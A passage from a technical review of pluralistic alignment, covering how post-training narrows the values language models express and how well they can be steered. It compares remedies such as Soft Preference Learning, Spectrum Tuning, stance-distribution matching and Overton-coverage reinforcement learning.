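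Post-trained models still learn something about people from examples. Mahbub, Pei and Feng (2026), in *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment*, gave chat models a description of a group, either alone or with sample answers from that group. With the samples, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 correctly predicted countries' most common survey answers 71 per cent of the time, about seven or eight percentage points more often than with the description alone. Accuracy did not improve significantly for Nigeria or Russia, and it fell for Brazil.

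The examples had to be consistent with one another to help. Mahbub and colleagues also tried sample answers inferred by a base model, choosing the set in which each answer was most predictable from the others. These worked about as well as the real ones. When the researchers altered them to be less consistent but equally accurate, the benefit disappeared on this test. These results concern only a group's most common answer, so they don't show whether the models could represent disagreement within a country.

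### Steering by instructions

Most users steer a chatbot by telling it what they want, and post-training teaches models to follow instructions. One could therefore object that post-training makes models more steerable in the way that matters most in practice.

There is good evidence that a post-trained model can still take up a view it does not favour. In *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour*, Arora, Schluter and colleagues (2026) tried to make models express 15 values, including honesty, curiosity and justice. They used a prompt that asked for the value, DPO on preference pairs that favoured it, or both. The models then responded to 6,360 writing requests about political issues, and another model listed the values in each response. The table shows how often the intended value appeared, averaged over the 15 values.

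| Model | Neither | Prompt only | Training only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, base | 1.4% | 1.2% | 8.8% | 27.4% |
| Llama 3.1, after SFT | 3.0% | 33.8% | 4.1% | 38.2% |
| Llama 3.1, fully post-trained | 2.8% | 16.2% | 4.3% | 21.5% |
| OLMo 2, base | 1.9% | 1.6% | 5.4% | 18.7% |
| OLMo 2, after SFT | 2.8% | 25.5% | 4.1% | 30.9% |
| OLMo 2, fully post-trained | 2.7% | 53.8% | 3.9% | 56.4% |
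| Mistral Nemo, base | 1.6% | 1.9% | 10.5% | 26.2% |
| Mistral Nemo, fully post-trained | 2.8% | 42.9% | 4.5% | 48.8% |

The prompt had almost no effect on the base models and a large effect on every post-trained one. SFT alone was enough to produce the large effect. However, the base models received no sample exchanges, which they usually need to follow a prompt. These values are also closer to character traits than to positions in a dispute, so a model that can sound curious on request may still be unable to argue against a policy that its training favoured.

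Liu, Diab and Fried came closer to testing that. They gave each model a persona made up of a demographic group and an opinion, such as a political liberal who supports a path to citizenship for undocumented immigrants. GPT-4 then judged whether each statement the model wrote supported the assigned opinion or its opposite. Among models built on Llama 2, the success rate was 81.1 per cent after SFT, 87.8 per cent after DPO and 90.3 per cent after RLHF. The RLHF models had different training data from the others, so their higher rate may not be due to the method. The study did not test any base models.

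The more steerable models, those trained with RLHF, also gave a narrower picture of each persona, with statements up to 58 per cent less diverse in meaning. All the models did worse when a persona held an opinion unusual for its group, such as a liberal who supports higher military spending, and they sometimes gave the group's stereotypical view instead. Yet 44.5 per cent of self-described liberals and conservatives in the Pew data held at least one of the ten beliefs most strongly associated with the other side. A model can therefore score well on steering and still produce the caricatures that steerable pluralism is supposed to exclude.

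Hu and colleagues tried to separate the benefit of post-training from its harm on SimBench, where models predict how a group of people answered a question. Across 13 pairs of base and post-trained models, they estimate that post-training added 6.46 points directly, probably through better instruction-following, and took away 1.74 points by making the predictions less evenly spread. Post-training helped most on questions where people mostly agreed, but post-trained models did worse than their base versions on the questions that divided people most. The direct gain may be partly an artefact, because base and post-trained models gave their predictions in different ways.

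SimBench also shows that models have more difficulty representing a specific group than the public as a whole. When the prompt named a group, the scores of five leading models fell by 1.3 to 4.6 points overall on the same questions. The fall was largest, at 9.9 points, for groups defined by how religious they were. Hu and colleagues chose questions on which groups differ a lot, so the fall is probably smaller on typical questions.

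The objection is therefore largely right about instructions in general. A base model is a poor choice for someone who wants to simply ask for the other side's case. But these averages combine requests that agree with a model's training and requests that go against it, so a model could do well on average while failing on the second kind.

### Training towards one side

Dierking and colleagues isolated requests that go against a model's training. As in their RLHF sweep, they used the everyday questions in CDEval and trained a separate copy of each model towards each side of six cultural values, such as individual choice versus group loyalty, or acceptance of hierarchy versus equal standing. The main experiment used SFT, with 12 runs each for GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4. GPT-4.1 mini had already been through OpenAI's post-training, so its runs measure the effect of further one-sided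 training on a finished assistant.

At each checkpoint, the researchers asked questions that the model had not trained on, including all the questions about work and family, two topics they had kept out of training. They asked each question with no perspective named, and then with an instruction to follow one side's principle. The instruction told the model to follow the principle "without exception" and added that an inconsistent answer would be wrong. A question counted as steerable only if the model chose the right option under each side's instruction, so a model that always took the same side would score zero.

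The table gives the averages for Llama 3.1. Its last column describes a later repair, explained below. On the seven-point scale for free text, 4 again means balanced and 7 means fully on the trained or requested side.

| Measure | Before training | After one-sided SFT | After recognition training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks the trained side by default | 50% | 100% | 90% |
| Follows instructions for both sides | 88% | 0.9% | 95% |
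| Recognises both sides' answers | 76% | 11% | 94% |
| Free text, default | 4.00 | 6.09 | 5.44 |
| Free text, told to take a side | 6.28 | 5.85 | 6.63 |

In multiple choice, the default shifted almost at once, as it had in free text, and steerability fell soon after. Llama's steerability dropped from 88 to 27 per cent after 48 updates, and was below 1 per cent after 1,314. Final steerability was also about 1 per cent on work and family, the topics kept out of training, so the models had learned to favour a value in general, not just the answers to particular questions.

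The collapse in steerability is real in this format, although a technical problem could have contributed to the low figures. The researchers trained the models to answer with a whole sentence but tested them on the letters "A" and "B", and by the end three of the 12 Llama models gave almost no probability to either letter. But steerability was no higher than 0.9 per cent even in the six runs that still put at least 80 per cent of their probability on the letters.

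When Llama had been trained to the point of choosing the trained side's option on almost every multiple-choice question, whichever side the instruction named, its free-text answers still leaned towards the opposed side if the prompt asked for it. That lean was about three-fifths weaker than before training, while requests for the trained side worked as well as before training.

A multiple-choice question is scored as either steerable or not, while the free-text score can fall by degrees. Even so, the same checkpoint's results differ strikingly between the two formats, most likely because the training examples were all multiple choice. People mostly ask chatbots for prose, so the fall to nearly zero on multiple-choice questions overstates how much steerability users would have lost.

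The team repeated the SFT experiment with Pew questions on which the majorities of two groups take opposite sides. On political questions, they trained Llama towards the answers of either very liberal Democrats or very conservative Republicans. Steerability fell from 46 to 31 per cent, a much smaller loss than before, partly because the model was much less steerable to begin with. Liu, Xu and colleagues had found something similar in their own Llama models, which rarely gave one party's answer when instructed to if their first round of SFT had favoured the other party.

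### "Can't" and "won't"

A model may fail to take the requested side because it can't identify which answer belongs to that side, or because it can identify that answer but gives its usual one anyway. Dierking and colleagues call these "can't" and "won't" failures. To tell them apart, they showed the model a principle, a question and the two options, and asked which option fitted the principle better. They specified in the prompt that they were not asking for the model's own preference. As with steering, they counted a question as recognised only if the model matched both principles to the correct options.

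Recognition and steerability fell together. On most questions where steering failed, the model also failed to recognise the right answers, which suggests that it was unable to take up the view. On a smaller set, it recognised the right answers but did not give them when told to.

The free-text results weaken that reading. The collapsed models could still, to some extent, write a few sentences in favour of group loyalty in a decision at work, which would be hard if they no longer knew what group loyalty implied about that decision. Training may have taught them to pick one side's option whenever they saw two, whatever the prompt asked. That habit would ruin the recognition score without removing any knowledge.

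The researchers then tried to repair the collapsed Llama models with more SFT on recognition questions alone, with correct answers for both sides. After a few updates, recognition and steerability both rose from near zero to over 90 per cent, and the models still chose the trained side by default on 90 per cent of questions. Steering also recovered on topics kept out of training and in free text. A developer could in principle keep a chosen default and still let users override it.

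Dierking and colleagues say that this does not prove that lost recognition caused the loss of steerability. The recognition and steering prompts have similar wording, so training on one may have carried over to the other. The repair also made the opposed side's option the correct answer half the time, which would break a habit of always choosing the trained side. And recognition and steerability don't always change in the same direction. On the Pew political questions, one-sided training raised recognition from 13 to 33 per cent while steerability fell.

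The repair had side effects. In one of the 12 runs, only 21 per cent of the free-text answers were usable afterwards, and in another the model's default on most questions went back to the side it had been trained against. Still, such a quick recovery would be hard to explain if the first round of training had erased what the model knew about the other side.

These experiments push a model towards one side with no opposing objective, which is harsher than ordinary post-training, where many aims compete. The researchers present them as a test of the direction of the effect, which they found to be the same with DPO and RLHF. In the hyperparameter sweeps, the strength of the KL penalty affected how much steerability a model lost.

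### Effects on other values

Dierking and colleagues tested each model only on the value they had trained, so their results don't show whether a model trained to favour individual choice also became less deferential to authority, for example. Arora and colleagues looked for this kind of spillover. Models trained and prompted to express creativity also expressed innovation more often, and the same happened with empathy and understanding, and with justice and fairness. Some of these pairs are near-synonyms, so the model that listed the values may have included the same trait under two names.

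The changes in behaviour are less likely to be just a matter of labels. The researchers gave the models 500 harmful requests. Models steered towards empathy, honesty or legality refused more of them than the originals, and models steered towards deception or violence refused fewer. Steering towards creativity lowered refusals even further. Steering towards any of the 15 values, including privacy and legality, made the models' language more empathetic and more validating of the user. Scores on tests of general knowledge and mathematics barely changed, so a developer who checked only those scores would have missed the other changes.

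However, these figures compare models that had both the training and the prompt with models that had neither. The table above shows that, in models that had already been post-trained, the prompt was mainly responsible for bringing out the intended value. It may also have caused most of the side effects.

Companies also train several values at once, which they call character training. *EigenBench* (2025) describes an open version by Maiya and colleagues. Developers first write a constitution, which is a list of principles for the model. They then use DPO on preference pairs generated to fit the constitution, and finish with SFT on text in which the model reflects on itself. A test on one 8-billion-parameter Llama model, trained on a constitution about being loving, indicated that the method worked.

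*Side Effects of Character Training* extends the test by taking models trained on different constitutions and scoring each model against all of them. Most models took on their intended values, but their scores on the other constitutions also changed. Prompting for a character could have different effects from training for it, and adding a prompt to a character-trained model could reduce some harmful behaviour.

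## Which changes to training keep a wider range of values?

Training less would keep more variety but reduce quality, so researchers have proposed changing what training rewards, what data it uses, and how developers prompt the finished model. These proposals support different kinds of pluralism, and few experiments have tested them on contested questions.

### A separate weight for entropy

The KL penalty rewards entropy and holds the model near its starting point, with a single weight for both. Slocum and colleagues separate the two in a method they call Soft Preference Learning. It maximises

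average reward + α × H(π) − β × H(π, π_ref)

H(π) is the entropy of the model's responses. H(π, π_ref), the cross-entropy, is high when the model writes text that the starting model would rarely write. Setting α equal to β gives standard RLHF. If a share p of raters prefers answer A to answer B, the optimum is

odds for A = (starting odds)^(β/α) × (p / (1 − p))^(1/α)

Setting α = 1 keeps the raters' odds at their original size, and a small β limits how much a lopsided starting model distorts them. In the earlier example, 60 per cent of raters prefer an answer that the starting model gives only 10 per cent of the time. Standard RLHF with β = 1 raised that figure to only 14 per cent, while α = 1 and β = 0.1 raise it to 55 per cent.

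The method also works without a reward model, by changing the DPO loss to

loss = −ln σ( α ln [π(y⁺) / π(y⁻)] − β ln [π_ref(y⁺) / π_ref(y⁻)] )

A large α preserves raters' mistakes as well as their values. The table shows how often the model would give each of two answers at the optimum if the starting model is equally likely to give that answer or its alternative.

| α | An answer that 60% of raters prefer | An answer that 1% of raters prefer |
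|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (standard RLHF at β = 0.1) | 98% | 1 in 10²⁰ |
| 0.2 | 88% | 1 in 10 billion |
| 0.4 | 73% | 1 in 98,000 |
| 1 | 60% | 1 in 100 |

If the second answer is dangerous advice that a few raters approved by accident, giving it once in 100 responses is far too often. Slocum and colleagues got the best results with α between β and 1. They suggest that noise in the preference data is one reason.

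Experiments on Soft Preference Learning used 7-billion-parameter Mistral models trained on HH-RLHF, with β = 0.1 and α from 0.1 to 1.1. The baseline was an ordinary DPO model sampled at higher temperatures, and the comparison covered nine pairings of a quality measure with a diversity measure. Soft Preference Learning gave a better trade-off between quality and diversity than the baseline on all nine, although other sampling rules did at least as well on three. Raising the sampling temperature flattens the probabilities of individual tokens, which makes absurd tokens more likely, and one of these can ruin a response. Raising α instead flattens the probabilities of whole responses, so the best response remains the most likely.

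In their test most relevant to values, each model wrote 32 responses to each of 60 statements from the political compass, and GPT-4o-mini scored the responses from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". At α = 0.2, the scores varied more than with ordinary DPO, and the text stayed mostly coherent. The researchers did not compare this variation with the variation in people's answers, so the result is evidence of more varied stances but not of distributional pluralism.

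Variety lowered the quality of single answers. On the easier school mathematics problems, first attempts were correct 34 per cent of the time with DPO and 22 per cent at α = 0.12. On the hardest problems, however, at least one of 128 attempts was correct 49 per cent of the time with DPO and 58 per cent at α = 0.11. More variety therefore helps someone who can check many answers automatically, but most chatbot users read only one.

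### Preference matching

Xiao and colleagues looked for a penalty that would make a model's probabilities match the reward model's preferences exactly. They derived −ln π(y), whose average is the entropy, so the objective becomes average reward plus entropy. The optimum is

π*(y) = e^(r(y)) / Σ e^(r(y′))

where the sum runs over all possible responses. This is Soft Preference Learning with α = 1 and β = 0, so the starting model has no influence. They also prove that replacing the KL divergence with another measure from the same family does not remove the bias.

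Most strings of tokens are nonsense, so rewarding entropy over all of them would push a model towards nonsense. Xiao and colleagues tested a version that considers only responses that resemble natural language. It reduced the KL divergence between the trained model and the reward model's preferences from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama 2 (7 billion parameters), and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT (1.3 billion). These figures measure closeness to the reward model, so they don't show whether the trained models came closer to people's preferences.

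Matching raters' preferences between responses also does not guarantee that a model will match how raters divide between stances. Suppose raters are evenly divided between two stances, so every response earns the same reward. If there are nine good ways to word the first stance and one way to word the second, the optimal model produces each wording 10 per cent of the time, and so takes the first stance 90 per cent of the time. Soft Preference Learning has a milder form of this problem when α is much larger than β.

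### Training on varied answers

SFT reproduces the proportions in its data, so data with many different answers to the same request should teach a model to vary its own. Spectrum Tuning, by Sorensen and colleagues, applies this idea. Each training text describes a task, such as predicting one person's survey answers or writing poems in a given form, and then gives examples in random order. The model trains to predict only the outputs, such as the person's answers, and not the questions or the description. A fifth of the texts leave out the description, and the model does not train on the first output in these because it would have no way to predict it.

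When the model predicts the first output, it has only the description, so it minimises its loss by giving each suitable output a probability that matches how often it occurs. Later outputs come from the same person or source, so the model can lower its loss further by using the earlier ones to predict them. The model sees each text only once, which discourages it from memorising particular answers.

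The researchers trained the base versions of Gemma 3, Qwen3 and Llama 3.1 (8 to 14 billion parameters) on 38,800 such texts and tested them on datasets left out of training. The table gives averages over the three model families.

| Measure | Base | Usual post-training | Spectrum Tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jensen-Shannon divergence from target distributions | 0.083 | 0.228 | 0.069 |
| Different valid answers per 100, from a description | 5.8 | 11.7 | 36.7 |
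| The same, from a description and three examples | 44.2 | 20.7 | 49.2 |

The tuned models matched target distributions modestly better than the base models did. On GlobalOpinionQA, Gemma and Llama improved but Qwen did not. The tuned models were much easier to use, however, because they put over 90 per cent of their probability on valid answers, compared with about half for the base models. The tuned models were about as good as the base models at inferring a person's views from examples, with better accuracy in 3 of 15 comparisons and worse in 2.

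In a smaller experiment, Sorensen and colleagues trained models on 3,900 texts in the same format, using either varied answers or tasks that test general capability. Divergence was 0.086 after the varied answers and 0.111 after the capability tasks. SFT therefore does not have to narrow a model much, and the choice of data matters. The damage from ordinary post-training also seems reversible, since Spectrum Tuning reached the same divergence (0.069) whether it started from the post-trained models or the base models.

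The resulting models are not a replacement for a chatbot. They often ignored instructions such as "in five words", and on standard capability tests they did about as well as the base models and generally worse than the usual post-trained ones. Sorensen and colleagues suggest that giving the single best chat answer and covering a wide distribution of answers may conflict so much that developers need separate models. They leave open whether companies could offer such steerable models and still maintain safety constraints.

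### A target for each stance

Dierking and colleagues propose that the developer write down how often each stance should appear. Let q be this target and p the shares of stances in the model's own responses. Their method, stance-distribution matching, maximises the usual RLHF objective on condition that KL(p‖q) stays below a chosen tolerance. In practice the condition becomes a second penalty, with a weight written here as λ:

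average reward − β × KL(π‖π_ref) − λ × KL(p‖q)

Their first theorem says that the target changes only how often each stance appears. Among the responses that share a stance, the optimum keeps the same proportions as RLHF. The second theorem says that the shares of the stances lie between the RLHF optimum and the target:

p(s) ∝ p_RLHF(s)^(1−w) × q(s)^w, where w = λ / (λ + β)

At β = 0.1, RLHF turns a 60 per cent majority into 98 per cent if the starting model is balanced. Adding a penalty for departing from a 60/40 target, with weight λ, reduces the majority's share to 90 per cent at λ = 0.1, 68 per cent at λ = 1 and 61 per cent at λ = 10. The penalty also stops the minority from disappearing as β shrinks. At λ = 1, the majority's share in this example never exceeds 69 per cent, however small β is. Because the penalty applies to the combined probability of all responses that share a stance,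 it isn't skewed when one stance has more wordings than another.

The version they tested is looser than the theory. One AI judge decides which prompts are relevant to the chosen value, and another places each response on a seven-point scale between the value's two ends. The software tracks recent scores and gives extra reward to responses whose scores are less common than the target distribution requires. It pools scores from all relevant prompts, because estimating a separate distribution for each prompt would take too many samples. As the researchers acknowledge, a model could therefore meet the target by always taking one side on half the questions and the other side on the rest. They argue that the mix across prompts is what matters in use. But a user who asked one of those questions ten times would get the same side every time, so the model would not be distributionally pluralistic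 on that question.

Two preliminary tests used an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. In the first, a reward model favoured competition over cooperation, while a target distribution covered attitudes to hierarchy. The probability of the competitive answer rose from 43 to 97 per cent, and the KL divergence from the target fell from 0.58 to 0.24. In the second, which used a different pair of values, the divergence fell from 1.12 to 0.67, mainly because the model gave fewer neutral answers.

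Neutral answers fell because both targets gave the midpoint of the scale a share of zero, and the judge uses the midpoint for answers that give both sides real weight. The training therefore penalised the answers that an Overton-pluralistic model would give. Another developer could choose a different target, but the case shows how strongly a few target shares can affect a model's answers. Dierking and colleagues leave the question of whether the method preserves steerability to later work.

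### Rewards for covering several views

*Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* trains a model to put several perspectives into one response. It first uses SFT to teach a fixed format, a list of perspectives followed by a readable summary. GRPO then rewards each response mainly for coverage:

coverage = reference perspectives matched / reference perspectives listed for the question

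An embedding model matches each perspective in the response to at most one reference. A response can earn up to 1.5 points for coverage, 0.3 for avoiding repetition and 0.2 for correct format. Without the reward for avoiding repetition, responses kept getting longer with little change in coverage. When avoiding repetition counted as much as coverage, coverage fell from 55 to 44 per cent on questions with five references.

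The researchers trained four models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. On Poole-Dayan and colleagues' Overton benchmark, scored by an AI judge, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 got 0.34 when the prompt asked for several perspectives. After training, it got 0.43 without being asked for them. The three smaller models gained only 0.03 to 0.05, small enough for the judge's errors to matter. GPT-5.4 scored 0.44 with only a prompt, so for a very capable model, a developer's instruction to cover several views may achieve much of what this training does.

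The trained Qwen3 beat GPT-5.4 by 47 to 39 on the researchers' own test, but that test draws on the same dataset as the training. The dataset's reference perspectives are also a weak guide to what people think, because a language model wrote them and people only reviewed them. The reward doesn't penalize a view that matches no reference, as long as it differs from the others in the response. A model could therefore learn to add fringe views, or to list several perspectives on a question with one right answer, and the coverage score would not show it.

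### Several models or several rewards

An earlier system, *Modular Pluralism*, also aimed at Overton answers. It uses a separate small model for each of several communities, fine-tuned on text from that community. Each community model comments on the user's question, and a larger model summarises the comments. Adding a community requires training only one more small model, but every answer requires running all the community models. In the comparison above, a version with six community models scored 0.39 on the Overton benchmark.

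In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) train one language model with several reward models. They sort raters into groups by alternating between estimating which group each rater belongs to and fitting a reward model to each group. They then train the language model to maximise the reward of whichever group is worst off. They tested this on GPT-2 and a 7-billion-parameter Tulu 2 model. *MPO* (2025) argues that balancing competing rewards makes training unstable and that fitting several reward models takes a lot of computation.

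Maximising the lowest reward protects small groups but does not represent them in proportion to their size. Suppose each of two groups gets a reward of 1 from the answer it prefers and 0 from the other group's. The best policy gives each answer half the time, whether the groups split 60 to 40 or 95 to 5. If a balanced answer would give both groups 0.7, the best policy always gives that answer. The method can therefore favour Overton answers, which present a range of reasonable views, but only if raters in both groups like them.

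*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) aims to represent groups proportionally without needing to know who belongs to which group. It defines a group as everyone who ranks the same answer first, and requires the model to give each answer with a probability of at least some fixed fraction of its group's share. But preference data compare answers in pairs, which may not reveal first choices. If half the raters rank three answers A, B, C and half rank them C, B, A, every comparison splits 50/50. The same happens if half rank them B, A, C and half C, A, B, although nobody then ranks A first.

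The comparisons limit how many raters can rank each answer first, since the share who rank A first can't exceed the share who prefer A to B. Sometimes these limits determine the first-choice shares exactly. In the earlier example, 60 raters rank the answers A, B, C and 40 rank them B, C, A, and standard RLHF at β = 0.1 gives B about 95 per cent of the time. The comparisons limit A to 60 per cent, B to 40 and C to 0. These limits add up to 100, so the first-choice shares must equal them. In general, Kim and colleagues work out every set of shares consistent with the data and choose a policy close to that set.

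Their method also limits how much a group can gain by misreporting its preferences, and the limit depends on the group's size. Its main drawback is that it considers only first choices, so it gives no weight to a compromise that everyone ranks second. The researchers offer an adjustable setting that moves the model from strict proportions towards an answer that beats every other in head-to-head votes, if there is one. They tested the method on recommendation tasks and on language models.

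### Group perspectives from a base model

Mahbub and colleagues use a base model to write examples that steer its post-trained version, without changing the weights. For a given group and set of survey questions, their search starts with random answers. The base model scores how predictable each answer is from all the others. The search then changes one answer at a time, keeping changes that raise the total score and, early on, some that lower it, to avoid settling too soon. The final set goes into the post-trained model's prompt as examples of what the group thinks.

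With these examples, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 predicted the majority answers of US political groups 82 per cent of the time, against 81 per cent when it used real survey answers. Smaller models gained less on questions about countries, and the examples made the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 worse on three of four datasets. Each search took four to six hours.

A few real survey answers can help when the base model has little information about a group. The researchers obtained four Nigerian answers to the questions where the search's predictions were least certain. Accuracy for Nigeria rose by about 33 percentage points to 70 per cent, compared with 42 per cent when the four questions were chosen at random. Such a large gain from four answers is surprising, and it comes from a single random seed. Perhaps the search had found a consistent set of views from another group, and the real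 answers moved it to the correct set.

Searching for consistent answers may also make people seem more consistent than they are. Many liberals and conservatives hold at least one opinion typical of the other side, and a set of answers that included such an opinion would score lower. On the Pew survey questions, the method gave no significant improvement for political independents, whose answers may be harder to infer from one another. However, an AI judge found that the method's free-text answers represented independents significantly better.

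### The remedies compared

| Remedy | Kind of pluralism | Data needed | Models tested | Effect on quality and safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft Preference Learning | Distributional | Ordinary preference pairs | 7 billion | Less accurate single answers; no safety test |
| Preference matching | Distributional | Ordinary preference pairs | 1.3 and 7 billion | Reproduces raters' errors along with their disagreements |
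| Spectrum Tuning | Distributional and steerable | Many answers to each task | 8 to 14 billion | Weaker than a normal assistant; safety an open question |
| Stance-distribution matching | Distributional, but only across prompts | A target, a reward model and two AI judges | 8 billion | No separate scores for quality or safety |
| Reinforcement learning for Overton answers | Overton | A list of perspectives for each question | 1.5 to 8 billion | Higher ratings from an AI judge; no safety score |
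| Modular Pluralism | Overton | Text from each community | Several of 7 billion, plus a summariser | Slower, since several models must run |
| Max-min rewards | None directly; protects the worst-off group | Preferences from varied raters | GPT-2 and 7 billion | Expensive and sometimes unstable training |
| Population-proportional alignment | Distributional | Preference pairs without group labels | Recommendation tasks and language models | Limits the gain from misreporting |
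| Coherence maximisation | Steerable | Survey questions and a base model | 7 to 70 billion | Weights unchanged; harmed the weakest model |

No published experiment compares these methods on the same model and the same contested questions, so the table doesn't show which works best. For a general chatbot, training for Overton answers looks most useful, because each user sees several views in one response. Spectrum Tuning has the best evidence for simulating a population.

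### Who sets the target?

All these methods aim at some target distribution or list of views, even if nobody writes it down. In Soft Preference Learning, preference matching and population-proportional alignment, the target comes from whoever rated the responses. In Spectrum Tuning, it comes largely from the people in the source datasets. With stance-distribution matching, developers choose the target explicitly, and Dierking and colleagues leave open how developers should choose it.

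The majority answer can depend on which population a model matches. If 60 per cent of a city's residents want more car-free streets but only 30 per cent of the country does, a model that matches the city will usually say yes and one that matches the country will usually say no. Splitting answers evenly between yes and no avoids choosing a population, but it gives a view held by 5 per cent of people half the answers.

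Whoever sets a target also gains influence that is hard to detect. A company could set a 70/30 split in favour of a policy it liked, and outsiders could discover this only by collecting many responses, because each answer would look like an ordinary opinion. Developers who use targets should therefore publish them, say which population they represent and let others test the model against them. Targets also make procedural pluralism, the question of who has authority over such choices, a practical matter.

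### Questions that should have no target

On questions of fact, the share of people who believe something is poor evidence that it is true. A model that matched public opinion on whether vaccines cause autism would misinform a fixed proportion of its users. Similarly, some people's approval is no reason for a model to occasionally help with serious harm. Other questions need consistent answers. If two people in identical circumstances ask whether they qualify for a state benefit, drawing their answers at random would treat one of them unfairly.

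In the theory of stance-distribution matching, prompts without a target keep the ordinary RLHF optimum, so a developer could set targets only for questions of value. The difficulty is identifying those questions automatically. The relevance judge in the preliminary tests checks whether people at opposite ends of a value scale would tend to answer a question differently. On a left-to-right political scale, the factual question of whether humans are warming the climate would pass that test in many countries. A safer procedure would also check whether the disagreement is about values or about an established fact. Many political questions involve both, such as whether a higher minimum wage is worth some lost jobs, and the factual part of the answer should not vary with the stance.

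Even some questions about preferences are better answered without sampling from a distribution. Xiao and colleagues give the example of a restaurant chain choosing between a vegan dish and a spicy meat dish, where it matters whether customers split 90 to 10 or 20 to 80. A model that matched customers' preferences would recommend one dish at random on each request, with probabilities equal to the customers' split. The chain would learn more from a single answer that stated the percentages.
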